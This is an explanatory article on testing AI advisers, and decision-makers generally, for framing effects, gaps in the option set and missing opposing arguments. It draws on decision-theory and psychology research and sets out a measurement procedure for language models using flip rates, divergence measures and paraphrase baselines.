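# Testing AI decisions for framing effects, missing options and the strongest opposing case

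## The decision procedure and the three tests

Three faults can spoil a decision before anyone weighs the options. The decision may depend on how the problem is worded and not only on its content, which is called a framing effect. The list of options may lack the best one, and the case against the favoured option may never be made. Decisions by people, committees and AI systems can all have these faults. The tests for them are to reword the problem without changing its content and see whether the decision changes, to check the list of options for gaps, and to find out whether the strongest opposing case existed before the decision did.

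Suppose a city asks an AI adviser whether to close an old bridge or keep it open. Engineers estimate a 98 in 100 chance that the bridge will stand through the coming year. When one official gives the adviser that figure, it recommends keeping the bridge open. When a colleague gives it the same finding as a 2 in 100 chance of failure, it recommends closing the bridge. Neither official mentions a weight limit, which would keep the heaviest lorries off the bridge and leave it open to everyone else, so the adviser compares only two options when the city has at least three. Before the adviser recommends closure, somebody should also ask how the detour would affect ambulance journeys. If nobody does, the recommendation may still be right, but it hasn't been tested against an objection that could overturn it.

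People's choices can change when the same facts are reworded. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) describes a 1982 experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many patients in 100 would live, and others read the same results as how many would die, such as 10 dying instead of 90 living. Among those who read the survival figures, 18% chose radiation therapy, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality figures.

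### Options, outcomes and frames

An option is something the decision-maker could do, such as closing the bridge. An outcome is a result the decision-maker cares about, such as a collapse or a year of long detours. An option's outcome usually depends on facts outside anyone's control, so each possible outcome is given a probability between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely it is. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to expected utility theory, the decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

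The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 whether or not it rains, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry without the umbrella has utility 10.

Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5  
Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

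The walker should take the umbrella. Suppose the utilities are instead 4 for taking it, 2 for leaving it at home and getting rained on, and 8 for leaving it at home on a dry day. The outcomes keep their order from best to worst, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. That reversal is reasonable because the stakes have changed. It would be a framing effect if the walker took the umbrella when told there was a 60% chance of rain but left it when told there was a 40% chance of a dry day.

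"Frame" here means the way a problem is described, as distinct from its options, outcomes and probabilities. The term has a wider meaning in decision theory, which Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, traces to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In 1981 they defined a decision frame as the decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice, which depends partly on how the problem is formulated and partly on the decision-maker's norms and habits. We use the narrower meaning because a tester can easily vary the text that describes a problem but has no direct way to vary an AI system's conception of it.

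Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, give a similar definition: a frame is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but still affects the choice, such as the order of candidates on a ballot paper. They also warn that some accompanying information is relevant to a rational assessment and so is not a frame. For example, telling the adviser that the bridge carries the only road to the hospital changes the problem. A tester who counted the resulting change of mind as a framing effect would be faulting the adviser for responding to relevant information.

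### The three tests in one notation

Salant and Rubinstein write a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is a set of alternatives and f is a frame. With D added for the decision procedure, D(A, f) is the choice that procedure D returns, given option set A and frame f. The decision procedure is whatever turns a described problem into a choice. For an AI adviser that means the model together with its prompt, its tools, its sampling settings and any rules that act on its output. The option set contains the options the procedure compares, while the feasible set contains everything the decision-maker could in fact do, listed or not. Each test then takes a sentence:

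- Framing test: hold A fixed, vary f across equivalent descriptions, and see whether D(A, f) stays the same.
- Completeness test: compare A with the feasible set, and look for missing options that could beat D(A, f).
- Opposing-case test: ask whether an argument against the leading option existed before D returned its choice, and whether that argument could have altered the choice.

The distinction between the feasible set A and the frame f matters. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) separates frame variation from variation in the feasible set within a single choice function, and notes that frames influence choices without constraining them. A streaming service that features certain documentaries on its front page makes viewers more likely to choose them, but viewers can still choose any other documentary in the catalogue. They can't choose one that is missing from it. Similarly, an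 adviser could pass every framing test the city devised and still never recommend a weight limit, because no rewording of "close it or keep it open" adds a weight limit to A.

An option can also drop out after somebody has listed it. Salant and Rubinstein describe a chooser with limited attention, who picks the one they most prefer from the first *n* alternatives they notice. If the weight limit is the option the chooser most prefers but the third they notice, and *n* is 2, they never pick it. The option set A holds only what the procedure compares, so the weight limit is missing from A even though the city's brief names the limit, and reading the brief would not be enough to find the gap.

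An opposing case is part of how D gets from the question to the answer, not an option or a description, so a tester cannot check for it by looking only at A, f and the choice. The tester needs a record of what came before the choice, or control over the order of events.

### How a language model produces a choice

The advisers discussed here run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that continue whatever text they receive, called the prompt. Besides the user's question, the prompt usually contains other text, such as the operator's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and retrieved documents. An answer from an earlier trial can therefore influence a later one if both are in the same conversation. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, avoid this by asking a model how probable an event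 is, then asking for the decision in a fresh context with the same evidence.

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

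The system then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. *T* is the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours the top-scoring token. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
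|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order in about 64 out of 100 runs and does something else in the rest, although the request never changes. The example treats each step as one token. In practice a step takes several, but once one token differs, the model computes every later token from a different text.

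For a language model, D(A, f) is better read as a set of probabilities, one for each option in A. A tester estimates them by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. Without this step, a tester can mistake random variation for a framing effect. Suppose the bridge adviser recommends closure in 70% of runs under both wordings, so the wording has no effect. A tester who runs each wording once will still get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

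Setting the temperature to zero, so that the system always takes the top-scoring token, removes the random draw but not all of the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the rest to server load. Servers process requests in batches, the batch size changes with the load, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The differences inside a model are usually tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change which token scores highest when the top two are nearly tied. Yamin and colleagues point out that users of production models cannot see or set the temperature. They therefore measure the noise by resampling the same prompts,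 and judge any effect against it.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several models, processors and batch sizes, and found that the noise was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The paper measured tokens rather than decisions, but where one word such as "close" or "open" settles the recommendation, finely balanced decisions are probably the ones that change from run to run for reasons unrelated to the question.

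A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Hydari and Iqbal stress that these steps are ordinary generated text, produced token by token, so two runs can reason differently simply because different tokens were sampled. The order of writing matters for the opposing-case test because each token depends only on the text before it. An objection that appears after the recommendation in the same response cannot have shaped it. An earlier objection could have, but its position alone does not show that it did.

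The model is also only one part of D. Hydari and Iqbal list other sources of variation in deployed systems, including changed search results, live databases and provider updates. A test result therefore applies to the whole procedure as it was at the time of the test, and a city that changes the prompt or the search tool has a new procedure to test.

### Testing without an answer key

The usual way to evaluate a system is to compare its answers with a key. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gives two reasons why this often fails for decisions. First, the key may not exist. For his study of insurance claims, he would have had to ask experts what they would choose in each case, at some cost, and the key would have depended on which experts he asked. Second, actual outcomes can't replace a key, because they reflect luck as well as the quality of the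 decision. If the city keeps its bridge open and the bridge stands, that is weak evidence that the decision was good, because the bridge had a 98 in 100 chance of standing even if the decision was bad. The remaining option is to state a standard of good decision-making and check the choices against it.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran such a check on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. They had it evaluate 200,000 positions in several orientations, using only positions in which rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. No human could have judged whether the evaluations were right. Yet on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the evaluations of a single position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When two equivalent boards get different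 values, at least one value is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. The same inference applies to the bridge, with one exception. If two options are equally good, wording is a poor way to choose between them, but an adviser that switches when the wording changes has made no mistake either time.

Yamin and colleagues apply the same thinking to decisions with stated costs. In one, a college must decide whether to offer a struggling student support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so offering support is the better choice whenever the chance of dropping out is at least 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. Six small models, asked to answer without written reasoning, made choices that contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of cases. The researchers could measure this without knowing which students dropped out.

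The three tests examine how a procedure reached its decision, so they can be used when nobody knows the right answer. They still require people to judge whether two descriptions are equivalent, what the city could feasibly do, and which objection is the strongest. People can often agree on those points even when they disagree about the bridge. Passing is also weaker evidence than failing. An adviser that recommended closing every bridge in the country would pass the framing test, because its answer would never change with the wording, but its advice would be useless.

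The three tests come from separate literatures and have no common name or single originator. Choice theory supplies the notation and the question of what equivalence demands. Decision analysis, which helps organisations make practical choices, includes research on how to find options, and the psychology of judgement includes research on both framing and the habit of considering the opposite view. Machine-learning evaluation adds checks of a system's outputs against one another. Fluri and colleagues class these checks as a form of metamorphic testing, a software method that checks whether a logical relation holds across several runs of a program.

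## Whether equivalent descriptions must lead to the same choice

The framing test assumes that a sound decision procedure makes the same choice when given equivalent descriptions of a problem. This property is called framing invariance, description invariance or extensionality. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it "so elementary that we hardly notice it" (quoted in Grüne-Yanoff). People often violate it, and researchers disagree about whether every violation is a mistake. The disagreement matters to a tester because an adviser that changes its answer for a good reason has not failed.

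### The disease problem

The best-known violation is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read the programmes' outcomes described in terms of people saved, and the other in terms of people dying.

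| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | 1/3 probability that "600 people will be saved", 2/3 that "no people will be saved": 28% chose it |
| Deaths (155 people) | "400 people will die": 22% chose it | 1/3 probability that "nobody will die", 2/3 that "600 people will die": 78% chose it |

With 600 people at risk, saving 200 means losing 400, so both rows describe the same certain programme and the same gamble. Each student saw only one wording, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the share choosing the certain programme fell by 50 percentage points, so if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

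They explain it with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risks. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at everybody dying, and the word "die" sets it at nobody dying. Saving 600 people seems less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. Losing 600 seems less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so they prefer a two-thirds chance of losing 600 to losing 400 for certain.

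The size of the framing effect varies widely. Anton Kühberger's 1998 review, which Grüne-Yanoff summarises, combined 230 effect sizes from 136 research reports and found an effect overall. But four of the ten experimental designs in the review were ineffective, including clinical reasoning tasks and evaluations of objects, and the effect was smaller in experiments that differed more from the disease problem. The 50-point drop is therefore a poor guide to how much wording would affect a decision about a bridge.

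### What framing invariance covers

Salant and Rubinstein's model gives the property a precise form. Someone who watches the choices D(A, f) without seeing the frames can record only the set of options that the chooser picks from A under some frame or other:

C(A) = {x : D(A, f) = x for some frame f}

Framing invariance means that, for every set of options A, the choice is the same under every frame f, so C(A) contains exactly one option. If a student would take the certain programme under one wording and the gamble under the other, C(A) contains both. A language model returns probabilities over options, so the equivalent requirement is that each option has the same probability under every frame.

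Salant and Rubinstein count the order of a list, the default option, the number of advertisements and the deadline as frames. The framing test limits the frame f to equivalent descriptions so that a tester can tell which influence changed the decision.

The order of the options can change a choice even when their wording stays the same. Salant and Rubinstein describe a chooser who goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough. If closing the bridge and imposing a weight limit are both good enough, this chooser picks whichever is listed first. If a tester rewords and reorders the options at the same time and the choice changes, the tester can't tell whether the wording or the order was responsible.

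A preference can also depend on how somebody asks for it. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) describe a 1971 finding by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic: people chose the safer of two bets, but when they set a price on each, they priced the riskier one higher. The principle at stake is procedure invariance, which holds that the method of asking should not change the preference. An adviser could violate it by recommending closure when asked to choose but scoring "keep open" higher when asked to rate both options out of ten. Some philosophers call this procedural framing, but it needs a separate test.

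Framing invariance does not apply when persuasion adds relevant information, such as the news that the bridge carries the only road to the hospital, because this changes the problem.

### The argument for invariance

The case for the principle is short:

1. The two descriptions give the same options, outcomes and probabilities.
2. Only options, outcomes and probabilities give reasons for a choice.
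3. So the choice should be the same under both descriptions.

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman defend invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions must lead to the same choice, by comparing it with the other principles behind expected utility theory. Many theorists reject cancellation, the principle that a choice should ignore any circumstance in which every option gives the same result. Tversky and Kahneman think one could also question transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. They treat invariance and dominance as essential. Dominance requires choosing an option that is better in one circumstance and at least as good in all the others.

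Grüne-Yanoff points out that invariance is nevertheless missing from the standard lists of axioms. According to Tversky and Kahneman, theorists assume it without stating it. Once a theory represents an option as a set of outcomes with probabilities, it no longer includes the words used to describe the option. This explains why nobody argued for invariance, but it isn't a reason to accept it.

Better support comes from an experiment in the 1981 paper, in which the students' choices would have cost them money. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. In the first they could take $240 for certain or a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second they could accept a certain loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, which 73% chose, was the certain gain with the gamble on the loss. Only 3% chose the gamble on the gain with the certain loss. Adding up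 each combination gives these results:

| Combination | With 25% probability | With 75% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Certain gain, gamble on the loss (73% chose it) | win $240 | lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain, certain loss (3% chose it) | win $250 | lose $750 |

The popular combination is $10 worse in every outcome, so no attitude to risk justifies choosing it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combined bets to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one.

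### Whether the wording changes the information

"200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that people read the phrase as "at least 200", and that they read "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the certain programme is better under the first wording than under the second, and people who switch programmes when the wording changes are responding to different outcomes.

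Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 26% when they read about deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but each group had only about 38 people and the reduction was not statistically significant. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even with the added word. They also report that when their colleague Uri Simonsohn used "exactly" in his classroom materials, 63% of his students chose to save 200 for certain and 25% chose to let 400 die for certain. Some people may read the numbers as Mandel suggests, but his reading doesn't account for most of the effect.

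Kühberger found in 1995 that a different change to the wording did remove the framing effect: describing the certain programme in full, as 200 people saved and 400 not saved. This result fits Mandel's account, because the full description leaves readers nothing to guess. It also fits prospect theory, because showing every reader both gains and losses weakens the difference between the wordings.

A speaker's choice of description can carry information even when the description is fully specified. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker uses. Two frames can be logically equivalent, meaning that each is true whenever the other is, without being information equivalent. In one experiment, each participant started with a full cup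 of water and an empty one, and poured water from the full cup into the empty one. Participants were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full when the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup" than when the experimenter asked for "a half-full cup". Both cups now held the same amount, but "half-empty" suggested a cup that had lost water.

Speakers reveal their opinions in the same way. Participants who knew that a research team was excellent were more likely to report its successes than those who knew it was poor, who more often reported its failures. A manager who hears "30 successes out of 50" therefore has slightly better evidence about the team than the number alone provides, and would be right to use it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar account of ground beef, in which "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean and "25% fat" suggests that it is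 usually less fatty.

A basketball experiment by McKenzie and colleagues shows that such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. People in one group rated a player more highly if they read that he "made 40% of shots" than if they read that he "missed 60% of shots". A second group read one of the two phrases and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read "made" tended to give the typical player a lower success rate. A third group read both figures, which removed the framing, along with one estimate from someone in the second group. They also rated the player more highly when that estimate came from someone who had read "made". In a follow-up, people who knew basketball well, and so had less need to guess what was typical, showed a much smaller effect. The same people were as susceptible as anyone else to a medical version.

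The account is harder to apply to the disease problem, where a single wording covers both programmes. A speaker's preference for "saved" would have to hint that the certain programme in particular was better, and McKenzie and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2006 paper, say that nobody has established this. The disease problem with "exactly" added is therefore a fairly good equivalent pair. Survival and mortality rates for a single treatment look simpler but are a worse pair, because a doctor's choice between them can signal how the treatment compares with the usual one.

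### Whether a description can supply a reason

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a rational person may respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing. His main example in *Rational framing effects* (2022) is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet cannot sail for Troy until he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

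Bermúdez thinks that both preferences can be rational because each description brings out a real reason. Someone who saw the killing only as obedience, or only as murder, would understand the situation less well. McKenzie and colleagues describe the ability he has in mind as flexibility of perspective, in which the decision-maker adopts each way of evaluating the problem, then thinks critically about how they are alike and how they differ.

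Critics reply that Agamemnon's preferences are plainly cyclical. He prefers the killing to failing the fleet when he sees it as following the goddess's will, but prefers failing the fleet when he sees the killing as murder. Describing the killing in two ways doesn't remove the contradiction. A cycle like this can cost him money. If he had committed himself to what he sees as murder, he would pay a little to switch to failing the fleet. Once somebody reminded him of the goddess, he would pay a little more to switch to following her will, which is the same killing he had paid to avoid.

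Bermúdez answers that the preferences are only "quasi-cyclical", because Agamemnon ranks outcomes under descriptions, and he ranks "following Artemis's will" separately from "murdering his daughter". This avoids the formal contradiction, but if a new description always makes a new outcome, the students in the disease problem were consistent too, and no pair of choices could ever violate invariance. The theory therefore needs a rule for deciding which descriptions create new outcomes. The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as the same when it would be irrational to prefer one to the other, but Grüne-Yanoff objects that the rule then can't help to explain what is rational.

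The example also gives less support to frame-dependent choice than it first appears to. Agamemnon would be obeying a goddess and ending his daughter's life whichever description he has in mind, so he can put both facts in one description and weigh them together. The descriptions help him notice his reasons, which is a good argument for looking at a problem in several ways before deciding, but a weaker one for choosing according to the last description considered.

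Natalie Gold and Christian List offer a more modest defence, which Grüne-Yanoff applies to the disease problem. The wording affects which considerations people reach first. "Saved" may lead them to the thought that it isn't worth risking that nobody survives, and "die" to the thought that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death. Someone might be disposed to accept both thoughts but reach only one before choosing. The beliefs they used are then consistent, even though their dispositions conflict. This makes the switch understandable in people with limited time, but the defence doesn't cover Agamemnon, who has both thoughts in mind.

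Incomplete preferences provide a stronger objection, because they allow frame-dependent choices without a cycle. Preferences are complete when, for any two options, the decision-maker prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. McKenzie and colleagues see no good reason why rational people must have complete preferences. They imagine someone who gives one attribute between two and three times the weight of a second. An option that scores 5 on both attributes beats one that scores 4 on the first and 6 on the second, at any weight in that range. The same option beats one that scores 4 and 7.5 if the weight is 3 but loses to it if the weight is 2, so the person's values don't rank those two. If the person picks one of them under one wording and the other under another, neither choice is worse by their own standards.

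A missing ranking differs from a tie because it can remain after one option improves slightly, while a tie cannot. When 7.5 is raised to 7.6, for example, the person still has no preference. Inconsistency therefore implies error for a chess position, which has one correct value, but not for a city that has never decided how much a year of detours matters compared with a small risk of collapse. Agamemnon may also have no overall preference between the killing and the failure, in which case the cycle never forms.

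An observer may be unable to tell from choices alone which kind of chooser made them. Salant and Rubinstein prove that, under certain conditions, the record C(A) is the same for someone with transitive but incomplete preferences as for someone whose choice depends on which consideration the frame triggers.

The objection has two limits. First, if the city's values permit either choice, they give no reason to let it depend on the wording, which lets whoever drafts the question decide. Second, choices that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together, as with the students who ended up $10 worse off. McKenzie and colleagues accept this but doubt that such cases are common outside laboratories. An adviser that answers thousands of related requests has more chances to make a harmful combination of choices than a student filling in one questionnaire.

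### Pairs that pass and pairs that fail

If wording can carry information, checking the arithmetic is not enough. Two descriptions form an equivalent pair only if their literal content is the same and a reasonable reader would draw the same further conclusions from both. Consider two reports on the bridge:

- "Last year's repairs left the bridge with a 98 in 100 chance of standing through the coming year."
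- "Last year's repairs left the bridge with a 2 in 100 chance of failing in the coming year."

The two sentences give the same figures, but they are not a good test of framing. An engineer would be more likely to write the first if the repairs had gone well and the second if they had been disappointing, and how well the repairs went affects how far to trust the bridge. An adviser that keeps the bridge open after the first report and closes it after the second may have made a sensible inference. The messages from the two city officials have a similar weakness, since the official who mentioned failure may have been passing on a worry.

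A better pair starts with the same text in both versions: "The bridge will either stand or fail in the coming year. Its chances are equal to the average for the city's bridges. The reporting software picks at random whether to give the chance of standing or the chance of failing." Only the last sentence differs:

- "The chance of standing is exactly 98 in 100."
- "The chance of failing is exactly 2 in 100."

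This pair passes because "exactly" rules out the "at least" reading and the two chances add up to 100 in 100. The comparison with other bridges supplies the reference point that a reader would otherwise guess from the wording, much as knowledge of the game did for the basketball experts. If the tester really does choose the wording at random, it gives no hint of anybody's opinion. The options and their costs should also be worded identically in both versions.

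No general rule settles which inferences a reader may draw, so somebody has to judge each pair of descriptions. Kahneman came to think that the decision-maker should do this, after considering both versions. People do not always agree with the experimenters that two versions are equivalent. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch that asked people whose choices differed between the two versions of the disease problem whether the versions deserved the same treatment. In one experiment 69% said they did, and in another 47%. For the bridge, the city officials who answer for the decision should make this judgement before they see what the adviser chose.

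A tester also needs to rule out ties and missing rankings. The two programmes in the disease problem save the same number of people on average, so someone who cares only about that average has no reason to prefer either. The tester can break the tie by changing the certain programme to 210 saved in one version and 390 dead in the other. Anyone who was indifferent between the original programmes should now choose the certain one both times. To rule out a missing ranking as well, the tester can state the costs, as in the college's decision about student support. If the costs and the probability make one option best, an adviser that changes its choice with the wording has chosen wrongly at least once.

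## How to test whether wording changes an AI's decision

The hard part of a framing test is interpreting a difference between the two decisions. A language model's answer can vary between runs of the same prompt, and it can also change after a harmless rewording that keeps the same frame. A tester has to measure both kinds of variation before attributing the difference to the frame.

### The procedure

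1. Record the facts of each case before writing any prompt. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, did this for 240 cases in healthcare, finance, careers and consumer rights. Each record named the decision, the possible benefit and harm, and the uncertain outcome.
2. Generate both wordings from the record with a fixed template. Theirs turned a recorded 80% into either an "80% chance of success" or a "20% chance of not succeeding". Write a harmless paraphrase of each case as well, to use as a baseline.
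3. Have people check that the two wordings are equivalent. Two annotators read all 240 cases, and the team revised any that failed.
4. Run each version in a fresh session, so that the prompt contains neither the other wording nor an earlier answer.
5. Repeat each version. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, ran each one 30 times under each condition.
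6. Randomise the order of the options in every run. Otherwise a tendency to pick the first option can distort the comparison.
7. Compare the decisions with each other and with the baselines described below.

Software can do part of the checking in step 3. In *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025) translated both versions of each software-engineering dilemma into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. They kept a pair only if both versions led to the same decision in the same number of steps. Three experts then reviewed a sample of 120 pairs and judged that 99% described the same task in both versions. A check like this can catch a missing fact or an altered number, but people still have to read the pairs to find hints in the wording that the software would miss.

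Every topic should appear in both wordings. Chandramouli and Gernand first described an outbreak and a reserve fund in terms of gains, and a storm and a wildfire in terms of losses. A difference between the two groups could have come from the topics, so they added a version of each problem in the opposite wording.

Repeating a prompt shows only how an adviser treats one particular bridge, and even then 30 runs of each wording give a rough answer. If the adviser recommends closure about half the time, the measured difference between the wordings has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. A claim about bridges in general needs many bridges, because repeated runs on one bridge still count as one case. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole scenarios, keeping all the answers about each scenario together.

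### Three measures of change

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision differs between the two versions:

flip rate = cases with different decisions ÷ all cases

With several runs per version, a tester can compare the majority decisions or average over every pairing of one run with another. Averaging also counts run-to-run variation, so the flip rate can be well above zero even when the wording has no effect. The tester must also decide in advance what counts as a different decision. Zhang and colleagues allowed "yes", "no" and "uncertain". The answer changed in 32.4% of their comparisons, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%.

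The difference in choice shares shows which way the wording pushes:

difference = share choosing an option under one wording − share choosing it under the other

In Chandramouli and Gernand's runs without extra information to read, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording, a difference of 62 points. Flips in opposite directions cancel out when only the percentages are compared. If rewording moves 30 bridges from "open" to "close" and another 30 from "close" to "open", the difference is zero even though 60 recommendations have changed.

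Both measures can miss a change in how strongly a model favours its answer. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing the probabilities themselves. Let P(k) be the probability of option k under one wording, Q(k) its probability under the other, and M(k) the average of the two. Then:

KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) × log₂(P(k) ÷ M(k))

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The Jensen-Shannon version is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

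| Probability of recommending closure | More likely option | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% becomes 85% | Closure both times | 0.021 |
| 52% becomes 48% | Changes from closure to keeping open | 0.001 |

If the tester takes the more likely option as the decision, the flip rate counts a change only when it reverses which option is more likely. It can therefore miss a large shift in probability and count a much smaller one. The problem is worst when nearly all the answers are the same. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, so small shifts in probability almost never produced a flip. In the paper's simulations, measuring the divergence between the probabilities detected moderate effects that the flip rate usually missed.

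Calculating the divergence requires the model's probabilities, which some providers don't release. A tester can estimate them from repeated answers instead. This also works better for a model that writes out its reasoning first, because its final probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to produce. The divergence also doesn't show which way the wording shifted the choice, so it can't replace the difference in choice shares.

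### What to compare a flip rate with

Yang and colleagues gave a small model 919 diagnostic questions to which the patient's gender was irrelevant. Swapping the gender words changed 14.9% of the answers. Paraphrasing one sentence in each question, without changing the gender, changed 14.1%. The difference was well within what chance could produce, so the 14.9% alone is not good evidence of gender bias. For a larger model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference was statistically significant, but it suggests a much smaller gender effect than the 7.4% alone would.

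Changing a patient's gender in a prompt requires changing some words, and a change in wording can alter the answer regardless of what the words mean. Gain-loss framing has the same problem. A raw flip rate therefore combines the effect of the frame, general sensitivity to wording, and random variation between runs.

To get the repeat-sampling baseline, which measures random variation, the tester sends the same prompt more than once and records how often the answers disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that answers to the same wording disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, compared with 34.3% for wordings with opposite frames. Estimated divergences need this baseline too, because two small samples of answers to the same prompt will rarely match exactly. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each of two versions of a prompt, pooled the twenty, and randomly split them into two new groups 10,000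 times to find how much divergence to expect if the edit had no effect.

The paraphrase baseline is the rate at which harmless rewording flips a decision, and it is usually harder to exceed than the baseline from repeated sampling. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Of these, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling could explain, but only 2 of those 14 also showed more change than paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for part of the drop, but a tester who compared only against repeated sampling would probably have reported several effects that paraphrase could also produce.

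A fair paraphrase changes about as much text as the frame does. On a question about whether a patient could manage at home, a model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases went from changing 5% of the tokens to changing 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore measured how much of the text each targeted edit changed, then had another model write a paraphrase that changed the same share to within half a percentage point, with up to 50 attempts. They matched the length of the edit, not the length of the whole text. The same can be done for the bridge:

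- Original: "The chance of standing is exactly 98 in 100."
- Reframed: "The chance of failing is exactly 2 in 100."
- Paraphrased: "The probability of standing is precisely 98 in 100."

The reframed and paraphrased sentences each replace two words or numbers in the original. Matching the amount of change is harder when the edit is long. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, Yang and colleagues matched only 43 of 196, and in the rest the paraphrase changed too little. A paraphrase that changes too little lowers the baseline and makes the edit look more influential than it is.

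Each case then has two results, one for the frame and one for the paraphrase, and a paired test compares them case by case:

Δᵢ = JSD(original, reframed) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

t = mean of Δ ÷ (standard deviation of Δ ÷ √N)

N is the number of cases, and a large positive *t* means that the frame changes the answers more than the paraphrase does. For flip rates, Yang and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew N cases at random with replacement, keeping each case's two results together, and recalculated the difference between the two flip rates. They repeated this 1,000 times to see how much the difference varied.

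With this method they re-examined MedPerturb, a 2025 study which reported that a patient's gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions more than they influenced human experts' decisions. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, two models and five measures. After a correction for the number of tests, 5 were significant. All 5 involved the smaller model and an edit that added expressive language, and none involved gender.

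The study had only 100 patient cases, so it could have missed modest effects. Some paraphrases may also have changed the medical meaning slightly, which would raise the baseline and hide real effects. The result undermines the earlier evidence for gender effects but doesn't show that there are none.

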